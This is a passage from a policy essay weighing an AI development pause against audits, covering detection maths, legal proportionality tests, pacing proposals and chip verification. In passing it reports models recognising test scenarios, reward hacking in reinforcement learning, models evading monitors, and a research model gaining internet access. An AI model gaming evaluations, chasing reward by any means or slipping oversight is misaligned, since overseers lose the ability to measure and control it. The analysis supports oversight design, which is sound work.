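|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | Audits | Pause |
| Lower bound, 80% confidence | 0.86 | Audits | Audits |
| Lower bound, 95% confidence | 0.19 | Pause | Pause |
| Worst case | 0.19 | Pause | Pause |
| Ambiguity aversion (square root) | 0.68 | Pause | Pause |

The table treats *c* as known, which favours the pause. Suppose instead that there is a two in three chance that rival countries will cooperate, and that a pause has a 90% chance of holding if they do and a 30% chance if they do not. The mean is still 0.7, but the square-root rule now gives the pause about 0.66, so audits score higher again.

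The mean seems the best starting point if the aim is to minimize the chance of a catastrophe. A government that has promised its citizens assurance has a reason to use a lower bound, provided it chooses the confidence level before seeing the results and applies the same level to the pause. Ambiguity aversion is harder to justify as public policy, because it can lead a government to choose the measure it expects to fail more often.

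### Checks that share a flaw

Adding a second evaluation to an unreliable one helps less if both share the same hidden flaw. Suppose the second also catches 76% of dangerous systems on average. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss a dangerous system is 0.24², or about 0.058. If any hidden flaw affects both, the chance is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.136, which is more than twice as high.

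Software engineers faced this problem when they had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions would not all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this was too optimistic, because some inputs are harder than others and separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. The chance that two versions both fail is higher than independence would predict, by an amount equal to the variance of the failure rate across inputs. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

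The same formula works for the evaluations. The variance of *s* is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7², or about 0.078, which is the difference between 0.136 and 0.058. An experiment confirmed the general problem using 27 versions of a program, written independently by programmers at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but across a million tests, several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

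A government would need four independent evaluations, or 14 that share the flaw, to reduce the chance that they all miss to less than 1%. Even 14 is optimistic, because it assumes that flawed evaluations still catch different systems by luck. If they all catch the same 20%, the chance of a miss never falls below 16%, however many the government adds. This could easily happen in AI testing. A model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others, and auditors who all trust a model's written reasoning will all be misled when that reasoning is wrong.

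A second evaluation can still be well worth adding. If the two evaluations share the flaw but otherwise miss systems independently, together they catch 86.4% of dangerous systems. With *e* at 0.95, the score rises from 0.72 to 0.82, which is higher than the score of a pause with an 80% chance of holding.

### Catching five systems in a row

Uncertainty about detection power can also make audits better than their average detection rate implies. Suppose developers build five dangerous systems, and a single miss would be fatal. If each audit independently had a known 76% chance of catching such a system, the chance of catching all five would be 0.76⁵, or 0.25. With the uncertain evaluation, the chance is 0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.2⁵, or 0.47.

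Each evaluation misses 1.2 of the five systems on average. The uncertain one misses mostly in the cases where it has the flaw, and it usually does well otherwise. When the first miss is fatal, further misses do no more damage, so it is better for misses to cluster. The same clustering was bad for two checks on one system, because the government needed at least one of them to succeed.

Howard explains how results change the odds. If the evaluation catches one dangerous system, that success is evidence against the flaw. The chance that the evaluation is flawed falls from 20% to about 5%, and its chance of catching the next system rises from 76% to 86%. If it misses the system instead, the chance of a flaw rises to 67%, and the chance of catching the next system falls to 43%. In Howard's own example, the failure of one nuclear power plant in a group that people believed to be safe can significantly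 raise the probability that a second will fail.

The advantage depends on the flaw being present throughout or absent throughout. *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* (Myers, 1993) distinguishes a probability that is fixed but unknown from one that changes at random before every trial. The mean is enough for a single trial, but decision-makers need the whole distribution for repeated trials with a possible catastrophe. If each new AI system brought an independent 20% chance of a flaw, the chance of catching all five would fall back to 0.25. Real evaluations probably lie between these two cases, because developers revise them but keep many of the same methods.

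Anyone who automatically marks down uncertain measures would therefore rank these two evaluations in the wrong order. Uncertainty alone does not always justify a discount, and it sometimes justifies a bonus.

A pause might still be much better than either. Audits prevent the catastrophe only if the government also halts all five systems, which lowers their chance of success from 47% to about 37%. A pause stops all five at once if it holds for the whole period, which has a 70% chance of happening. Auditors would need a detection power of about 98% to match that. The prospect of many dangerous systems is therefore a stronger argument for a pause than doubt about *s*, but the argument is much weaker if most of the systems that auditors miss would do only limited damage.

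### Alexy's second law of balancing

In legal theory, the best-known way of discounting uncertain claims comes from Robert Alexy, whose theory of rights underlies the strict reading of the necessity test. His first law of balancing is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) adds a second law, that the more heavily a measure interferes with a constitutional right, the more certain the premises behind it must be.

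He combines the two laws in a weight formula:

Weight of the right = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the right the state restricts, and the bottom line describes the interest it protects. *I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how seriously the protected interest would be harmed without the measure. Each is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. *W* is the importance of each principle in the abstract, on the same scale. *R* is the reliability of the assumptions, which is 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1 and gives way if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the choice to the legislature.

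Alexy illustrates this with a German ruling on cannabis. The Federal Constitutional Court was unsure whether a criminal ban was necessary, but upheld it because it found the legislature's assumptions "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. The interference with liberty was certain, so its reliability was 1. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the denominator could be no more than 4 × 1/2, or 2. A serious interference would have made the result 4 ÷ 2, or 2, and the ban unconstitutional, so the court must have regarded the interference as moderate at most.

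A broad AI pause would interfere seriously with developers' freedom to do business, and a catastrophe would seriously harm human life, so each scores 4. Suppose it is only plausible that audits would not be enough, which scores 1/2. If human life and the freedom to do business have equal abstract weight, the result is 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, and the pause fails. If human life has an abstract weight of 4 and the freedom to do business has a weight of 2, the result is (4 × 2) / (4 × 4 × 1/2) = 1, and the legislature may choose whether to impose the pause.

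This discount works against the pause. Under Alexy's second law, the case for restricting the right needs to be certain, including the claim that milder measures will not do. The law therefore does not support premise 2 in its strong form. If anything, it supports the American judges who made the government prove that filters were inadequate.

Sánchez Barroso objects that the second law fails for poorly understood catastrophic risks. The early Covid-19 lockdowns were severe and rested on unreliable assumptions, so they would probably have failed the test, although early action saved many lives. He suggests considering the probability of the harm, its size and the reliability of the evidence together, so that a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. On this basis he would accept the first lockdowns in Italy and Spain but reject the smoking bans that some countries justified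 by Covid-19 alone, since those bans were unlikely to prevent much harm.

A finer scale can partly answer this objection. Alexy also proposes nine grades of seriousness, which run from 1 to 256 and double at each step. On the three-grade scale, a pause and human extinction both score 4. If the assumptions are merely not evidently false, the result is 4 / (4 × 1/4), or 4, and the pause clearly fails. On the nine-grade scale, extinction could score 256, and a short pause might score 64, the lowest of the serious grades. The result is then 64 / (256 × 1/4), or 1, which leaves the choice to the legislature. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the finer scale reflects how much worse extinction is than a pause.

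Reliability scores are also crude. Judges might class both a claim they think 60% likely and one they think 85% likely as "plausible", and both would lose half their weight. Pirker (2013), in *Proportionality Analysis and Models of Judicial Review*, describes a later refinement by Matthias Klatt and colleagues, who separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values and advise judges to take the pessimistic view when in doubt. Pirker thinks this is more realistic but makes the formula harder to use, because judges must also put numbers on the variables it adds.

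Alexy (2014), in *Principios formales*, accepts the separation and multiplies the two reliability scores. The lowest possible combined score is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. He says a score this low almost completely destroys the power of even the strongest reasons for interfering with a right, and he considers that result plausible. It is plausible if the two doubts are different, but if both come from the same missing evidence, the judge has penalised one gap twice.

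### Counting the same doubt twice

Governments could easily make this mistake with audits by allowing for the hidden flaw once when they estimate *s*, again when they set the burden and standard of proof, and again when they consider irreversibility.

One way to discount audits is to set a standard of proof for whether they are good enough. If the pause has a 70% chance of holding, audits are 15.5 percentage points more reliable than the pause when the evaluation works properly and 51 points less reliable when it has the flaw. Under the formula for inductive risk, and leaving aside the other drawbacks of a pause, the government should rely on audits if the probability that they are good enough is above 51 / (51 + 15.5), or about 77%. That probability is 80%, so audits narrowly pass, as they did when the government compared 0.72 with 0.7. The two methods agree because they account for the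 same flaw in different ways. If the government raised the standard to 95% because audits are unproven, it would be counting the flaw twice.

Irreversibility makes a catastrophe equally worse whether a missed danger or a broken pause causes it. If the harm doubles, the expected harm doubles under both measures, so the comparison between *s* × *e* and *c* does not change. Irreversibility can justify accepting greater burdens from a pause at the balancing step, and it gives option value to waiting for better information. But it does not affect how often the evaluation misses a dangerous system, so it is not a reason to lower *s*.

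Officials can check for double counting by imagining that researchers knew the detection power was exactly 0.76. The catastrophe would be just as irreversible, and trusting audits wrongly could still do more harm than pausing needlessly, so precautions based on those facts would remain. Any deduction that disappeared was for the uncertainty itself and would need its own justification, such as a promise of assurance. Officials would also have to make a similar deduction from an uncertain pause.

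The mistake can decide the comparison. Suppose officials start with the score of 0.72, which already allows for the flaw. They take off a fifth because audits are unproven, then a fifth of what remains because a miss would be irreversible. The score falls to 0.46, below the 0.7 for the pause. To reach 0.7 after both deductions, audits would have to start with a score of 1.09, which is impossible because a probability can't be higher than 1.

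## Dependability of a pause

If audits prevent the harm 72% of the time, a pause with a 70% chance of holding is slightly less dependable than audits, while one with an 80% chance is more dependable. Premise 5 of the argument for discounting audits is that a pause is more dependable than audits and evaluations, so the argument's supporters need a reason to believe the higher figure. They also need to show that a pause would stop the dangerous work if it held.

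Suppose a ban on large training runs has an 85% chance of holding for two years, but developers could build one in five dangerous systems by improving a model they already have. The ban then has a 68% chance of preventing the harm (0.85 × 0.8), so it is slightly less reliable than the audits. Perfect compliance would raise this only to 80%.

### What inspectors have to observe

Proposals for a pause differ in what they forbid, and therefore in what an inspector has to find out.

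| What the rule forbids | What inspectors must find out | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a certain size | How many chips ran, and for how long | Efficient small runs, and improvements to finished models |
| Using more than a set share of computing power for AI research | What each job on the chips was for | Ideas that need few experiments |
| Training a model that predicts text better than a set limit | How well the model predicts an agreed text | Gains from later stages of training |
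| Continuing after a model shows a dangerous ability | Whether the model has that ability | Every ability that evaluators miss |

A pause triggered by a dangerous ability depends on the evaluations it is meant to replace. If evaluators catch 76% of dangerous systems and developers obey 95% of pauses, the pause prevents the harm 72% of the time, the same rate as the audits. It may still do more good when it works, because a single finding could stop similar projects at every company.

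In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) proposed four options for American regulation, and the most ambitious has the same weakness. The government would set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe (about 11% a year if sustained), and outside assessors would enforce it. They consider this the best system if a government ran it well, but they admit that assessing risk is subjective, which leaves more room for official incompetence or malice.

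The simplest option Lifland and colleagues describe is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could impose such a rule with little preparation.

### Limits on training runs

Large training runs became the usual target for regulation because they were easy to spot. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, which took huge amounts of scarce chips and electricity. Regulators could see who was buying these and could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run.

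That prediction has become much less reliable. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in a training run to decide which models count as frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

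Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a longer analysis the same day. He thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. A developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run and without slowing its research. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

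A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms become more efficient. If they become *g* times as efficient each year, a training run of *C* operations will achieve after *t* years what would take *C* × *g*ᵗ operations today. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would, after about two years and one month, allow models as capable as those that take 10²⁶ operations today.

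The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit, but smaller runs are easier to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, and takes about 1.4 kilowatts if we include its share of the cooling. A secret run lasting six months would need approximately the following:

| Size of the run | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
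| 10²⁵ operations | 1,600 | 2.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 160 | 220 kilowatts |

A 22-megawatt site needs a large grid connection, which somebody has to build. A large office building can use 220 kilowatts. The same work takes fewer chips when they are newer, so these power figures will also fall.

One argument for limiting training runs is that it may also slow progress in algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. Developers who could not do large runs would lose most of that benefit. Davidson doubts that this effect would slow self-improving AI much, though he says companies would have to publish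 more data before anyone could be sure.

### Pachocki's limit and Kaplan's reply

If the size of a training run is a poor guide to the model it produces, regulators could limit a measured property of the model instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one such property in November.

Developers train large models in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. During reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for solving problems and behaving well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. Researchers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next piece. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of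 4, and a better model would have a lower one.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. 机器之心 reports that he sees several advantages in perplexity. It summarises broad ability in one number, does not top out as benchmarks do, and can be checked before developers begin reinforcement learning, which may introduce new risks.

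Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. However, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes, OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

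Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

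| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the industry had frozen loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made up to late 2025.

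Kaplan also objects that companies could make their loss look worse than it is, for instance by changing how they finish a training run or by training the model on a slightly different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would give up almost nothing by doing this, whereas to lower its score on a capability index it would have to make a worse product or lie. At the 2026 rate, a company that made its loss look just 0.03 higher would hide about ten weeks of progress.

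Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could evade a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text with a Z in it. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that switched to a new training objective for reasons that might be legitimate. Even honest companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, because the companies divide text into pieces differently and test on different data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on one shared dataset.

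The third drawback Kaplan sees in a limit on pretraining is that it would push developers towards smaller models and more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a flaw in how one exercise awards points can teach a model to pursue points by any means. He offers some evidence that better pretraining helps. In automated tests of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

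That evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admits. It covers only four models, and the largest also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. OpenAI worries, by contrast, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the AI systems monitoring them will get stronger too. The first drawback doesn't depend on this argument, because it follows from OpenAI's own figures.

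Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and estimates of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These measurements would track the danger more closely than loss does, but most of them are evaluations, so anyone who discounts evaluations would also have to discount a limit based on them.

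Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss, though they accept that it is incomplete. They think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They see the incompleteness as a reason to add other limits rather than reject this one, unless adopting it would make companies less willing to accept the others. They also want someone to judge disputes, because Pachocki did not say who would.

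### Caps on computing power for research

If algorithms are driving progress, a government could try to slow the research that produces them. In a version of this idea in Lifland and colleagues' August post, companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results they published, leaving no more than 5% for secret work on better models. Auditors would not have to decide whether the safety research was really about safety, because rivals could use anything it revealed about making models more capable.

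*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, sets out a more detailed plan. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. The company would then have to keep capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) below a cap. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of computing power, and most of the rest goes to customers.

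The plan still needs a very intrusive third-party audit, but the auditor has to establish what the chips were used for, not whether a model is dangerous. Companies are starting to collect the necessary figures. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed three measures that the company planned to let outside evaluators verify, including its allocation of computing power.

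Dean and Larsen want each report to describe about 30 projects from outside the capped category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If 10% of that computing power was really going to capabilities research, a report would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% was, the chance would be 45% for one report but more than 95% over five reports, or ten weeks. An auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

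The plan is most vulnerable in its definition of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that they cannot define the category crisply. Training models on human feedback, for example, owed a lot to safety research and also helped turn language models into successful products.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that a definition must cover enough activities that cutting them would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but it would also stop safety research and keep models from the public. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions,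 though they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that take very little computing power. That seems reasonable as long as researchers need large experiments to test ideas, but much less so if AI systems learn to find good ideas without much computing power.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand determined cheating. With extra measures, they hope to limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a cap of 15% could use 21% for capabilities research, or 40% more than the rule allows. Such a cap would still be a large cut from 64%.

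Larsen and Dean (2026) introduced the plan a day later in a post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They thought a year was "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and wanted governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

### The company pauses of 2026

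Companies did stop some of their own work in 2026, so there is a little evidence about how this goes in practice.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would halt some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

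Anthropic's pause, by contrast, did not follow a particular accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and protecting its models from theft.

These cases show that a leading developer can stop. OpenAI halted its most important work at short notice, resumed eleven days later with better containment, and still released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A regulator who ordered a halt could also expect the technical steps to be quick. The 35-second system is the kind of tool a binding pause would need, although OpenAI built it to control its own models.

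But the companies chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. A binding halt has to work even on a company that thinks it is unnecessary or expects a rival to cheat. It also has to hold despite the temptation to break it, which is small over eleven days but could be enormous over three years. Companies that volunteer to stop are probably the most likely to obey a law, so their record is weak evidence of how others would behave.

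OpenAI's September pause also happened only because someone noticed the internet access. The episode is therefore evidence for detecting a problem and then halting, which is how audits are supposed to work.

Kaplan's own objection to limits on pretraining applies to Anthropic's delay. The company can continue reinforcement learning on its existing models, including an unreleased one that scored 186.3 on the capability index in November, compared with 179.4 for the best Claude model on the market. Six weeks without pretraining may therefore slow Anthropic by much less than six weeks.

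### Secret work, relocation and catch-up

The longer a pause lasts, the more likely it is that somebody will break it. If the chance of that were 1.5% each month, a three-month pause would have about a 96% chance of holding. A two-year pause would have a 70% chance, the figure used in the comparison with audits, and a ten-year pause only 16%. The monthly risk would probably change over time. It might fall as inspectors gained experience, or rise as chips got cheaper and people began to doubt that the danger was real.

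The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no binding agreement, but the moratorium held for almost three years, longer than many people would predict for an AI pause. France had not joined, and exploded its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and carried out dozens of explosions in about two months, including the largest ever. It had clearly prepared for this series of tests.

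Secret violations were difficult in that case because a large nuclear explosion is easy to detect. Biological weapons are a better comparison for work that people can do indoors. The 1972 treaty banning them had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then ran a huge secret programme for most of the next two decades. Western governments learned the programme's scale largely from defectors.

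Anthropic has warned that AI resembles the harder case. Its June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself*, excerpted in 龙玥's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, pointed out that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other purposes. The incentive to cheat is also very strong, because whoever continues while the others stop may gain the lead. The same essay argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or temporarily pause.

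Work could also move abroad openly. A country's laws can still apply to its companies overseas, and large data centres are hard to move, but researchers can change employers and foreign rivals can continue. This is the main practical reason Amodei (2026) gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cites the technology's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

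Only the point about rival states bears on whether a pause would hold. The benefits belong at the balancing step, and if AI can be built safely, a pause is unnecessary whether or not it is feasible. Amodei runs a company that would lose a lot from a halt, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. He wants speed limits on self-improving AI and cooperation with China on safety. This plan has some of the same difficulty, because a speed limit also gives an advantage to anyone who ignores it, though a smaller one than a full stop does.

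Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China as well. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, and could steal American algorithms, so a slowdown would leave them less to copy. A rival eight months behind would catch up after eight months of an American pause if it kept its normal speed, but would need sixteen if half its progress depended on copying. This would leave more time for negotiations, but the rival would still catch up eventually, and nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American work.

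A pause can also achieve little even if everyone complies, because research continues during it. If companies kept improving their algorithms at half the usual speed during a one-year ban on large training runs, they could put six months' worth of improvements into their next models as soon as the ban ended. The lasting delay would be only six months. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic's reply to Pachocki raises the same problem.

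The jump could be dangerous in itself, since auditors would face models much more capable than any they had tested. Thieves could steal the unused algorithms before the ban ended, and a company that broke the rule could catch up quickly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, a cap on research shifts chips to other work, and companies could later shift them back. They think an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They add that governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limits gradually.

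### Verifying an international halt

The most complete answer to the problem of rival states is to include them in the pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor.

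Sixteen such chips would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed just below the threshold for declaring its chips could do little with today's methods. Because methods may improve, the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Kaplan's analysis suggests that the research ban is essential, because a limit on chips alone would weaken as algorithms improved. The research ban is also much harder to verify, since a researcher can work on an algorithm with a laptop and a whiteboard, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence agencies to detect the work.

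Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it and that the political will to adopt it did not exist. Developers have since made another year of algorithmic progress. Larsen and Dean argue that a year's delay should be used to set up durable arrangements, and they still name a MIRI plan for an international agreement as one of them.

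Researchers have worked out in some detail how to inspect the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each run, and inspectors would check that the records could have produced the snapshots. If a country secretly used 16,000 of its million declared chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors who examined 200 chips at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 16,000. If the run used only 160 chips, they would have to examine nearly 19,000 to have a 95% chance. Sampling declared chips would not find undeclared ones, so Shavit's scheme also requires governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

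In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some use security features inside the chips or separate devices that monitor them from outside, and others depend on people, including whistleblowers. A violator would have to get past all of them, but these checks can share a weakness too, since a government that controls the site, the staff and the local intelligence service may be able to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

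Inspectors' ability to detect hidden training runs is as unproven as auditors' ability to detect dangerous AI, but it should be easier to measure. Governments could pay one team to hide training runs in real data centres and another to look for them. The hidden models could be harmless, because a run of 10²⁵ operations needs much the same chips and electricity whatever it produces. Auditors who practise on planted faults, by contrast, cannot know whether a real danger will resemble them. A test in cooperating countries would be less informative about whether inspectors could find a secret site in a country that refused to take part.

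## Partial and combined measures

A government could employ both inspectors who look for hidden training runs and auditors who look for dangerous models. It could also pause one kind of AI work and audit the rest. Anyone applying the necessity test would then have to compare whole policies, as the WTO did in a dispute about retreaded tyres.

### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

A retreaded tyre is a worn tyre with a new outer layer, and it doesn't last as long as a new one. Discarded tyres are a health risk because they can catch fire and mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria breed in them. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, expecting drivers to buy new tyres or ones that local firms had retreaded from Brazilian waste. The European Communities challenged the ban in Brazil–Retreaded Tyres, which reached the Appellate Body in 2007.

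The European Communities proposed many milder alternatives to Brazil's import ban, and the WTO Appellate Body rejected them all. Brazil already had some of them, at least in part. It encouraged local retreading and made manufacturers and importers dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. The Appellate Body held that these measures complemented the ban and so could not substitute for it. It reasoned that replacing one part of a policy with another would weaken the whole by "reducing the synergies between its components". Landfills and incinerators dealt with tyres only after they had become waste, and both could release toxic substances. Recycling was too expensive to handle enough tyres.

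Brazil also argued that a ban could be necessary even if it contributed very little, because it wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that an import ban restricts trade as much as any measure can, so it has to make a "material contribution" to its aim. Brazil could show that contribution with forecasts, or by reasoning from assumptions that the evidence supported, and didn't have to measure it.

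*Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*, a summary by the American trade office (USTR), records that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres passed the necessity test. Brazil still lost the case because it had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc after a regional tribunal ruled against it. The Appellate Body found the exemption discriminatory, since it had nothing to do with health. A partial AI pause would be open to the same objection if it spared a favoured company or an ally for reasons unrelated to danger.

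### Audits as part of a pause

During a pause on training, auditors could keep monitoring models already in use, check that companies are obeying the pause, and help the government decide when to end it. A government that used audits this way could argue that they complement the pause but cannot replace it.

However, the argument that milder measures complement a ban, rather than replace it, could protect almost any ban. A government could introduce a weak version of every milder measure and then call them all complements. The European Communities had asked Brazil to enforce its existing rules better, which sounds like a real alternative, but the Appellate Body treated that as complementary too. With AI, it would be fairer to compare the best audits the government could run with the same audits plus a pause.

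Suppose again that audits prevent the harm 72% of the time and a pause has a 70% chance of holding. If the two fail independently, together they prevent the harm 92% of the time. The pause adds 20 percentage points, which is surely material. But somebody who breaks a pause may also hide from auditors. If that happens in half the cases where the pause fails, the combined figure drops to 81%, and the pause adds only nine points. Audits alone could match 81% if their detection power rose from 76% to 85%, so a developer challenging the pause would have a reasonable case if it could show how to achieve that improvement.

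The developer could also offer several milder measures at once. The European Communities complained that nobody had assessed its proposals together, but the Appellate Body replied that the panel had considered them "either individually or collectively" and found them inadequate. A package can therefore count as an alternative even if none of its parts would be enough alone.

### Amodei's five principles

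The most prominent package in late 2026 came from Amodei, in the essay in which he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed five principles for American legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and would work roughly as follows:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
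2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block internal use or training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it.
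5. The government blocks training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

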